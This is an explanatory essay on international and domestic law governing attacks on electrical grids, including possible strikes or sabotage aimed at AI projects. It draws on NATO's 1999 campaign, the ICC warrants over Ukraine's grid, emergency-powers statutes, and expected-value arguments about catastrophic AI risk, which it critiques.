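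In 1999, NATO attacked Serbia's electrical power system, including a site that supplied the air defense network. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) estimated that NATO had killed about 500 civilians in all, and advised that no incident required an investigation. This advice was not a finding that each attack was lawful, and the committee chose not to consider whether NATO had a right to go to war.

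The committee also discussed repeated attacks, which a state would probably need to gain years of delay. The tribunal's judges had suggested that a series of borderline attacks could become unlawful through their combined effect on civilians. The committee was more cautious, saying that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. Someone would still have to compare the total harm with the campaign's goals.

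### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has treated missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system between October 2022 and March 2023 as possible crimes, according to TRT World's *ICC issues arrest warrants for Russian military chief, ex-defence minister*. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June it issued warrants for former defense minister Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, the head of the general staff.

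Kobylash's charges include attacking civilian objects, causing excessive harm to civilians, and inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. The charge of excessive harm could succeed even if he showed that some of the installations were military objectives. The International Criminal Court (ICC)'s *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* listed him as at large in November 2026, and none of the four has stood trial. RFE/RL reported in January 2026 that President Putin faces an ICC warrant for abducting children but none over the energy strikes.

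A warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect is responsible. Russia's security council dismissed the warrant for Shoigu as "insignificant" and denied that the court has jurisdiction. No international tribunal has yet held anyone criminally liable for unlawful drone and missile attacks, according to an analysis in Just Security.

The warrants still show that officers and ministers can face personal charges for attacking a grid. Such warrants would do less to deter the United States and China from attacking each other, because neither has joined the court. The court could act over a strike on the territory of a member such as Britain or Japan, which also host large data centers.

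### Damaging the supply at home

A government that damages a power supply on its own territory does not breach the Charter, but it needs authority under domestic law. If officials could not disconnect the site, the powers available to them would depend on the country.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is unusually explicit about the destruction of property. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security, ministers can make temporary regulations that allow it, with or without compensation. They must show that the measure is proportionate and that existing powers may not be enough, and Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days. The Act does not mention AI, but an AI system that causes deaths or disables communications could fit its definition of an emergency.

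An American president would have less certain authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without support from Congress. Officials could rely on public necessity, an old doctrine that excuses destroying property to prevent a greater disaster. In 1853 California's highest court applied it to a San Francisco official who had ordered a house blown up to stop a fire. The danger in that case was visible, but a court might need days of expert testimony to decide whether an AI model was dangerous.

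Governments do not always have to pay for what they destroy. In 1952 the US Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila depots the US Army had destroyed before Japanese troops arrived. In 1965 British judges ruled that the owners of oil installations destroyed in Burma were entitled to compensation, but Parliament promptly passed a law canceling that right. An enemy army was close in both cases, so a company that lost its power supply in peacetime would have a stronger claim. Foreign owners might also have a claim under an investment treaty. Leeds Beckett University (2026) counts 2,660 international investment agreements and examines whether they could cover Amazon's losses in the Gulf.

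Private individuals have none of these powers. Under American federal law, seriously damaging an energy facility carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. In 2025 a court sentenced a neo-Nazi leader to 20 years for conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore, though no one lost power.

A defendant could plead necessity, arguing that the crime prevented a greater harm. Courts generally require an immediate danger, no lawful alternative and a realistic chance that the act would prevent the harm. In 2006 Britain's highest court refused to let protesters justify damage at an air base by arguing that they were trying to prevent an illegal war in Iraq. Someone who attacked a substation to stop an AI project would have an even harder case, because the danger is disputed, campaigning is legal and the developer could resume its work when the power returned.

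### Whether catastrophic stakes change the balance

Suppose a government believes that a rival's project has a 1% chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths. Even if a power cut had only a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, it would save 800,000 lives on average, far more than a blackout in one town would kill. The government could add that the imminence rule exists to ensure force is necessary, and that its last chance to stop a superintelligence may come long before any visible attack.

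There is some legal support for giving weight to extreme stakes. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defense if its survival were at stake. Dunlap also considered wider dangers in his argument about Iran, including famine caused by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow limited force, such as "narrowly targeted airstrikes", against superintelligence projects after all diplomacy has failed. The force would have to stop once the threat was gone.

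The arithmetic can justify almost anything, including a national blackout based only on a guess, and the rival could use the same figures to justify striking first. It also leaves out the risk of war. If the attack raised the chance of nuclear war by just a tenth of a percentage point, and such a war would kill a billion people, it would add a million expected deaths, more than the 800,000 lives it would save.

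Existing law gives a single government little room to make such a calculation. According to Lawfare, the advantage must come from the particular attack, not from the broad aims of a campaign, and cannot be speculative. The doubt the court expressed in 1996 concerned a state already entitled to defend itself. International law excuses some breaches committed to avert a grave and imminent peril, but not acts of aggression. The ICTY committee recalled a debate in the 1950s over whether UN forces had to obey the laws of war when fighting on the side of good. The debate ended when people realized that the law would protect nobody unless both sides followed it.

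High stakes are a better argument for agreeing on rules in advance. States that joined the proposed treaty could settle what evidence would justify action and who would judge it, but they could not remove the Charter's protection from a state that stayed out. If that state were China or the United States, it could also veto a Security Council mandate. Governments can act without a treaty by regulating their own developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life already obliges them to take precautions against catastrophic AI.
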